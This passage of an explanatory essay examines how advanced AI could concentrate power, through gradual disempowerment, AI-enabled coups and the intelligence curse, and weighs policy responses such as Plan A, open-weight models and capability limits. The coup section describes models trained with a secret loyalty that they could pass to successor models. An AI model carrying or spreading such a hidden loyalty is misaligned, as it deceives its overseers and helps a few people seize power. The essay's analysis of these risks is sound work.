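In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this process could cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and governments without anybody seizing power. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, and perhaps eventually unable to compete. The law may add to the pressure, because an employer must pay a minimum wage, social security contributions and the cost of safe working conditions for a person, but faces few such costs for an AI.

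Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over. This could make the change hard to reverse. If law firms train no junior lawyers for ten years, they will have few senior ones who can tell whether the AI's contracts are sound. Carvalho (2025) warns in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that competition from AI could reduce human ability, because people would invest less in learning and have fewer successful people to learn from.

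People might not notice the loss as it happens. In the milder version of the scenario, they grow richer through investments or government payments while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. The economy appears to be thriving by ordinary measures such as GDP.

These arguments are about incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or a public backlash could interrupt it. The first actors to replace their staff might also fail so badly that their rivals keep theirs.

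### The power to refuse

An actor that replaced its people with autonomous AI would be harder to restrain even if it gained no speed, because it would no longer depend on people who could refuse its orders. In August 1991, hardliners who had tried to seize power in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers could help stop the coup without better weapons than the plotters had because the plotters needed their cooperation.

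Large undertakings have always required such cooperation. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. The leaders of such organisations have to persuade at least most of their workers that the work is acceptable. Leaders of an organisation staffed by AI, with the advantages in copying and coordination that Patel describes, would not have to persuade a human workforce.

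Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, set out three ways in which this could help a few people seize a government:

- A head of state could order military AI that obeys him personally instead of the law.
- Someone at an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty, which officials would then unknowingly install throughout the government.
- A small group could have sole access to the AI that is best at planning a coup, developing weapons or breaking into computers.

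A model with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to its successors if it helped to train them, as 80,000 Hours points out.

The plotters might not need a large force. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country when the rest of the army stood aside. However, 80,000 Hours observes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, let alone succeed. But these democracies have all had human soldiers and officials, so their record is weak evidence of how safe they would be without them.

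Access to AI would not restore the protection citizens had when soldiers and officials could refuse to carry out orders. With a good model, a dismissed soldier could write a better protest letter, find a lawyer and organise a march, but could no longer stop an operation by staying in the barracks. Similarly, a tax official replaced by software could object to the government ruining its opponents, but could no longer obstruct it by refusing to do the work.

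This also qualifies Orwell's rule that cheap weapons favour ordinary people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites research on the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power became less concentrated. But iron weapons gave ordinary men power partly because armies needed so many men to fight with them. Cheap autonomous drones would not create the same need.

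### When a government does not need its citizens' work

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people provide profit or taxes and can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI did the work, that reason would disappear. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that rely on oil or minerals and often neglect their people. Their argument is similar to Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, but extends it from employers to the state.

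Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending bring in 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike would soon threaten most of its income. If taxes on AI companies grew until taxes on wages and spending brought in only 5%, the same strike would barely affect the budget, even if every striker was richer and had a better AI model than before.

Oil states show that this loss of leverage does not always cause neglect. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263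 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect most plots early and put down an uprising with autonomous drones. They think democracy offers a better chance. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Research they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

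Citizens can overcome this incentive, at least where they already have strong institutions. AI would test those institutions harder than oil has. Oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners a reason to educate people for other work, and even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials. Carvalho adds that rich countries built their welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions. He expects that elites who no longer needed workers would have little reason to keep public education or support a universal basic income, though he presents this as an unlikely extreme.

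### What could hold a defector back?

Much work involves delays that AI alone cannot shorten. Suppose half of the 100 hours in the earlier example was time for concrete to set or for a court to hear a case. The task would take about 60 hours with 10 hours of human review and about 50 without it. Defection would save about a sixth of the time, which may not be worth the extra mistakes. These delays are common in factories, laboratories and armies. A defector would probably gain its first large advantages in trading, hacking and propaganda, where such delays are rare. The delays may shrink as robots improve and as governments let AI handle more official procedures.

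Legal liability can make a company pay for the harm that its unreviewed decisions do to others. In the earlier example, if each mistake did as much harm as 20 good tasks did good, the defector would lose money if it had to compensate the victims. But liability only works if somebody discovers the harm and proves who caused it, and if the defector obeys the court. It therefore restrains an insurer much better than it restrains a president with a loyal army of machines.

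Some customers will keep choosing human workers. Freelancers are still finding work, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours than others. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but argue that parents without wages could not pay one, and that a government that did not need educated workers might not either. Even where the preference for people survives, it protects only some kinds of jobs, so a country could keep human teachers, nurses and musicians while replacing all its soldiers with AI.

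Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. This would replace part of the protection soldiers and officials now provide, and it might sometimes work better, since nobody can threaten an AI's family. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, and copies of one model are likely to react alike. If 1,000 soldiers each independently had a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about 100 would refuse. If 1,000 copies of a model had the same 10% chance but all reacted alike, there would be a 90% chance that every copy obeyed. The protection would be stronger if several developers supplied the models, as Finnveden suggested for military units, and if outsiders could test them.

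Rivals could also agree to keep people in charge and punish anyone who does not. This would address the insurers' problem, because each of them might be glad to keep human approval if the other two had to. Such an agreement is harder between armies, because no court could enforce it and each would fear that the other was cheating. Inspectors can count missiles, but they might miss a change from human to automatic approval, which may be only a setting in a program. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that companies that profit from replacing people will use some of the profits to influence the rules. And an authority strong enough to stop anyone from breaking the agreement would itself be a concentration of power, which Carlsmith feared about limits on competition in general.

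### How could anyone tell in time?

People can punish a defector only if they notice the defection while the defector still needs them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. If the share of revenue from AI companies' taxes rose towards these levels in other countries, their governments would have less reason to care about workers. But this sign would appear only after AI had replaced a large part of the workforce.

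Changes inside organisations would appear sooner. Staff numbers alone could mislead, because people may remain in their posts while making no real decisions. If five officials between them approve 10,000 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, each decision gets about 14 seconds, which is too little time to read a file. An inspector could also insert a few deliberately wrong decisions and count how many the officials catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the scans. For an army, a useful measure would be how many people must agree before its machines can fire, and whether those people answer to different commanders.

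AI companies are the hardest actors to monitor and perhaps the most important, since they could replace their own researchers before anyone else had models good enough to do so. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study in which a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from August to October 2026. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a wide range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

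People would need this kind of early warning, but outsiders could not check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A company that meant to use its lead against others would have little reason to let METR in. Tests of published models are a partial substitute because anyone can run them without the developer's permission, but they cannot cover models that a company keeps to itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

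## What policies would wide access need to keep power balanced?

Noticing that one organisation has pulled ahead helps little if nobody can respond. Several recent proposals are meant to keep any organisation from getting that far ahead, but they address different weaknesses in the case for wide access.

| Proposal | Weakness it tries to repair | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down frontier research and publish it | The leaders' models get too far ahead of everyone else's | Governments gain too much power over AI |
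| Make companies share technology | Large organisations outgrow small ones | Companies may invent less, and the largest still own the most computers |
| Protect open-weight models | Users depend on a few providers | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Build shared or public models | Only a few companies can afford to build AI | Keeping up with the frontier costs too much |
| Agree on limits to AI's abilities | Competition pushes companies to move too fast | Limits may protect the leaders from competitors |

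### Slower research that everyone can read

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, unlike its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a prediction. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, companies would have built it in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained its four principles in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

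- **Buy time.** Governments ban "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research.
- **Publish the research.** Companies reveal nearly everything about how they train frontier models, but customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries have models of similar ability.
- **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the computers that each side built during it stop working.

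Kokotajlo thinks the first two principles would bring about the third. The ban would stop the leader from using AI research to widen its lead, and publication would help the others catch up. Suppose a company is eight months behind because it takes that long to work out each of the leader's new methods. If the leader published them immediately and the company needed two months to apply them, its lag would fall towards two months.

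Computing power would spread less than knowledge. Kokotajlo says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but not its lead in computers, and the deal in the scenario locks in some of that advantage. A company elsewhere might build an equally good model but have enough computers to run only a tenth as many copies.

Krier, who proposed the bargaining agents, objects that capping AI is a poor way to spread it, much as rent control is a poor way to increase the housing supply. Krier also expects companies to invent less if they have to publish what they find. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it wants fewer new algorithms, because an algorithm can't be taken back once it is known.

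Plan A would do less for individuals than for companies and countries. People could not download the best models, because Kokotajlo does not want terrorists to remove the safeguards, so most would still have only API access. They would be better off than today's users in one respect, because outside experts could read how a company trained its model and look for deliberate bias. Kokotajlo compares this to ingredient labels on food.

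The plan also does little to keep people's work necessary. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2037. Governments limit the growth of computing power and robots to one doubling a year, sell permits for that growth, and share the proceeds among citizens. Kokotajlo argues that this spreads economic power, but people who live on such payments would have the weak bargaining position that Brynjolfsson warned about.

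### Could the two countries trust the deal?

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which each country could declare and let the other inspect. The monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a jointly checked data centre that could analyse the records without exposing private information.

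A government might still hide some chips. In one branch of the scenario, China builds a secret project under a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo thinks this project would have too few chips to overtake the open projects within a couple of years. He argues that if a project that small could build superintelligence in two years, today's largest data centres could do it in months, and the current race would be even more dangerous than he fears.

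This is a good reason to prefer the deal to a race, but it does not show that the deal would be safe. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres would then achieve little. The commenter preferred to restrict what researchers can publish. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They would also remove the main way for other companies to catch up.

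Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal broke down, a company that had once needed a year to reach superintelligence might need only a month. Plan A's principle of reversibility addresses this danger by letting each country disable the other's new computers. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Or the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its new ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory.

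In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that such vulnerable data centres might tempt a country to strike first during a false alarm. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, compares the arrangement with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the sign of a dangerous AI project might be only a disagreement among experts. Tom Davidson raised the opposite problem, that a country might let a rival cheat because both countries could lose their computers if it punished the rival.

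The plan's authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. He still considers it the least bad plan he knows of.

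Some of the steps don't depend on an agreement with China, so one country could take them alone. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use at most 20% of their computing power for research and the rest to serve customers. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50% and make AI slightly cheaper to use. The project's list of shorter-term policies also includes a limit on how far companies' internal models can be ahead of the ones they sell. These two rules are less ambitious than the full plan, but they address the gap between AI companies and their customers more directly.

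### Making large organisations share

Plan A focuses on AI developers. In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Buterin asks more generally why large organisations do not keep growing until they dominate everyone. Economies of scale give them an advantage, because an organisation with twice the resources can often achieve more than twice as much. If a company is twice the size of its rival and grows by 12% a year while the rival grows by 10%, it will be almost three times the rival's size after 20 years.

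Buterin argues that two things used to limit the concentration of power. Large organisations were hard to coordinate, and their knowledge leaked out as employees changed jobs and competitors took products apart to copy them. Automation now makes coordination easier. Companies can also let people use a product without letting them examine or change it, as they do with AI models they run on their own servers. People around the world can therefore use a technology that its maker still controls.

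His first remedy is to make knowledge and control spread faster. Governments can require common standards, as the European Union did when it made phone makers adopt USB-C charging ports. They can ban contracts that prevent staff from joining a competitor. They could also tax products according to how closely their makers guard the technology, and charge nothing to companies that share it.

His other remedy is what the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability, which means making a product that works with an existing one without its owner's permission. For example, an app could show posts from a social network but let users choose which ones they see, so they could keep their contacts without accepting the network's ranking. An AI customer might similarly use an independent tool to move years of instructions and records to another provider, which would make switching easier.

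But a platform may have good reasons to block tools it has not approved, because a program that copies a customer's records for a competitor may look much like one that steals them. Interoperability also does not change who owns the computing power, so a user who can easily leave one giant company may have only two others to choose from. Spreading dangerous knowledge can also help attackers, which is why Buterin wants to combine these policies with d/acc.

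### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models spread control more directly. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models, several of which are open-weight. Four days after those reports, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter against "premature restrictions", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

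Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes three main arguments about power: open-weight models create competition among developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications; they protect customers from being locked into one provider; and they give defenders access to models comparable to those attackers use.

The companies admit that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models is also risky, because a failure in one could affect everyone who depends on it. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and invest in shared data and testing tools. They also defend distillation, one of the main ways weaker developers can catch up, but accept legal action against companies that unlawfully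 copy closed models.

More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed it after it was published, even though they offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic did not sign. It had said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but its decision not to sign does not show that it wanted a ban.

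Many of the signatories have a financial interest in open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them, and Microsoft rents out computers. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to publishing their strongest models. The long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that the companies will give up any of their own power, though their financial interests do not make the letter's arguments wrong.

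In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting open-weight models on safety grounds. He considers the worry about such restrictions reasonable after the withdrawal of Fable 5.

Plan A and the letter disagree about whether people should have their own copies of advanced models. The AI Futures Project argues that publishing the training code and data would do more to reveal hidden bias than publishing a model's parameters, which are hard to interpret. Removing a finished model's safeguards also takes much less computing power than training a new model from published instructions. A commenter on the project's reply to Krier disagreed, because many current methods for inspecting a model need its parameters. One of the plan's authors then acknowledged that outsiders could not fully examine most of the training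 data.

Kokotajlo has said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights. A compromise might let people download models up to some level of danger and keep more dangerous ones in monitored data centres. The people who set that level would decide how far the models everyone else could download lagged behind the most advanced ones.

People who download a model still depend on whoever chooses to publish the next one. Shared alternatives, such as the volunteers' model BLOOM and the AI Alliance's Project Tapestry, could reduce that dependence if their contributors controlled what they built. Cost is the main obstacle. If the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, a shared project would need about 90 times as much after three years to keep its place. A public project that stayed a year behind would be much cheaper, but it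 would not protect people from an opponent with a frontier model.

### Limits on what AI can do

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

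They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a model would be allowed to have.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A company could use this to make a model much better at hacking or running a business without making it better at predicting text.

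An effective limit on how quickly leading developers advance could help balance power. If they had to stay at one capability level for eight months, a developer six months behind could reach that level before they moved on. That developer's customers would then have models about as good as anyone's.

However, limits can entrench the companies already ahead. Suppose proving that a model is safe costs $100 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the proof, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million could not afford it. The leading companies would also know the most about the technology, so they could push for rules they already meet.

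Slowing down could also harm customers if companies used safety as an excuse to stop competing. Chatbot subscribers made a similar accusation in September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

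Antitrust law exists partly to stop large companies from dividing up markets, so a broad exemption could weaken an existing check on their power. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Public limits set by law would avoid some of the problem, because competitors and customers could challenge them. Smaller developers might also need help paying for the safety tests.

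### Who restrains the enforcer?

Whoever enforces these policies must be strong enough to make the leading companies obey. A regulator that can make a company publish its methods or switch off its computers could also use that power to punish the government's critics. Krier argues that Plan A understates this danger, given that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have. Krier also argues that moving power from AI companies to the state would not solve the problem.

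The AI Futures Project replies that the American government already has great power over AI. It can use emergency laws to take control of a company's production, or export controls to block a model, as it did in June 2026. Under Plan A, foreign governments and the public would at least be able to see more of what the American government was doing. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, so there would be no world regulator.

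This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks governments are weak today, but it does not show that giving them more access would be safe. Plan A would have governments monitor data centres' network connections. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that this could let them read almost anything people ask an AI to do. The plan would allow guaranteed deletion of customers' records on computers equivalent to up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and up to 100 billion chips' worth of computing without that guarantee. If the world reached both limits, only about one-millionth of its AI computing would have the strongest privacy protection.

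Kokotajlo answered that the plan could allow much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse if a few companies raced ahead in secret. But a commenter on the critique pointed out that the governments carrying out the plan could drop its privacy rules and keep the rest. China and the United States have reasons to stop each other from building dangerous AI, but not much reason to protect each other's citizens.

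It is also unclear who would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works, which American regulators consider dangerous. The American president and Xi Jinping threaten and bargain until they agree to ban it. Bans depend on each nation's bargaining power, so most countries would have little say. Kokotajlo suggests that a country like Mongolia could gain influence by hosting data centres, but few countries could do that.

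Making information public does not guarantee that people can act on it. When an interviewer asked Kokotajlo whether full transparency would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, he said it would not be enough. He suggested that the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress could oversee the president's decisions about AI.

Such checks can fail in two ways. Suppose three bodies oversee the power to shut down an AI company. Each has a 10% chance of obeying a president who wants to misuse that power, and a separate 10% chance of obeying a company that wants to avoid a justified shutdown. If the bodies act independently, the chance of failure depends on how many must agree:

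| Bodies that must approve a shutdown | Chance that the president can misuse it | Chance that the company can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 3% | 3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring more approvals protects people from the government but makes it easier for a company to escape control. A majority rule among three bodies keeps both risks fairly low, but only if the bodies are independent. If the president appoints all their members, or if they all rely on the same company's AI for advice, one actor may be able to capture all three.
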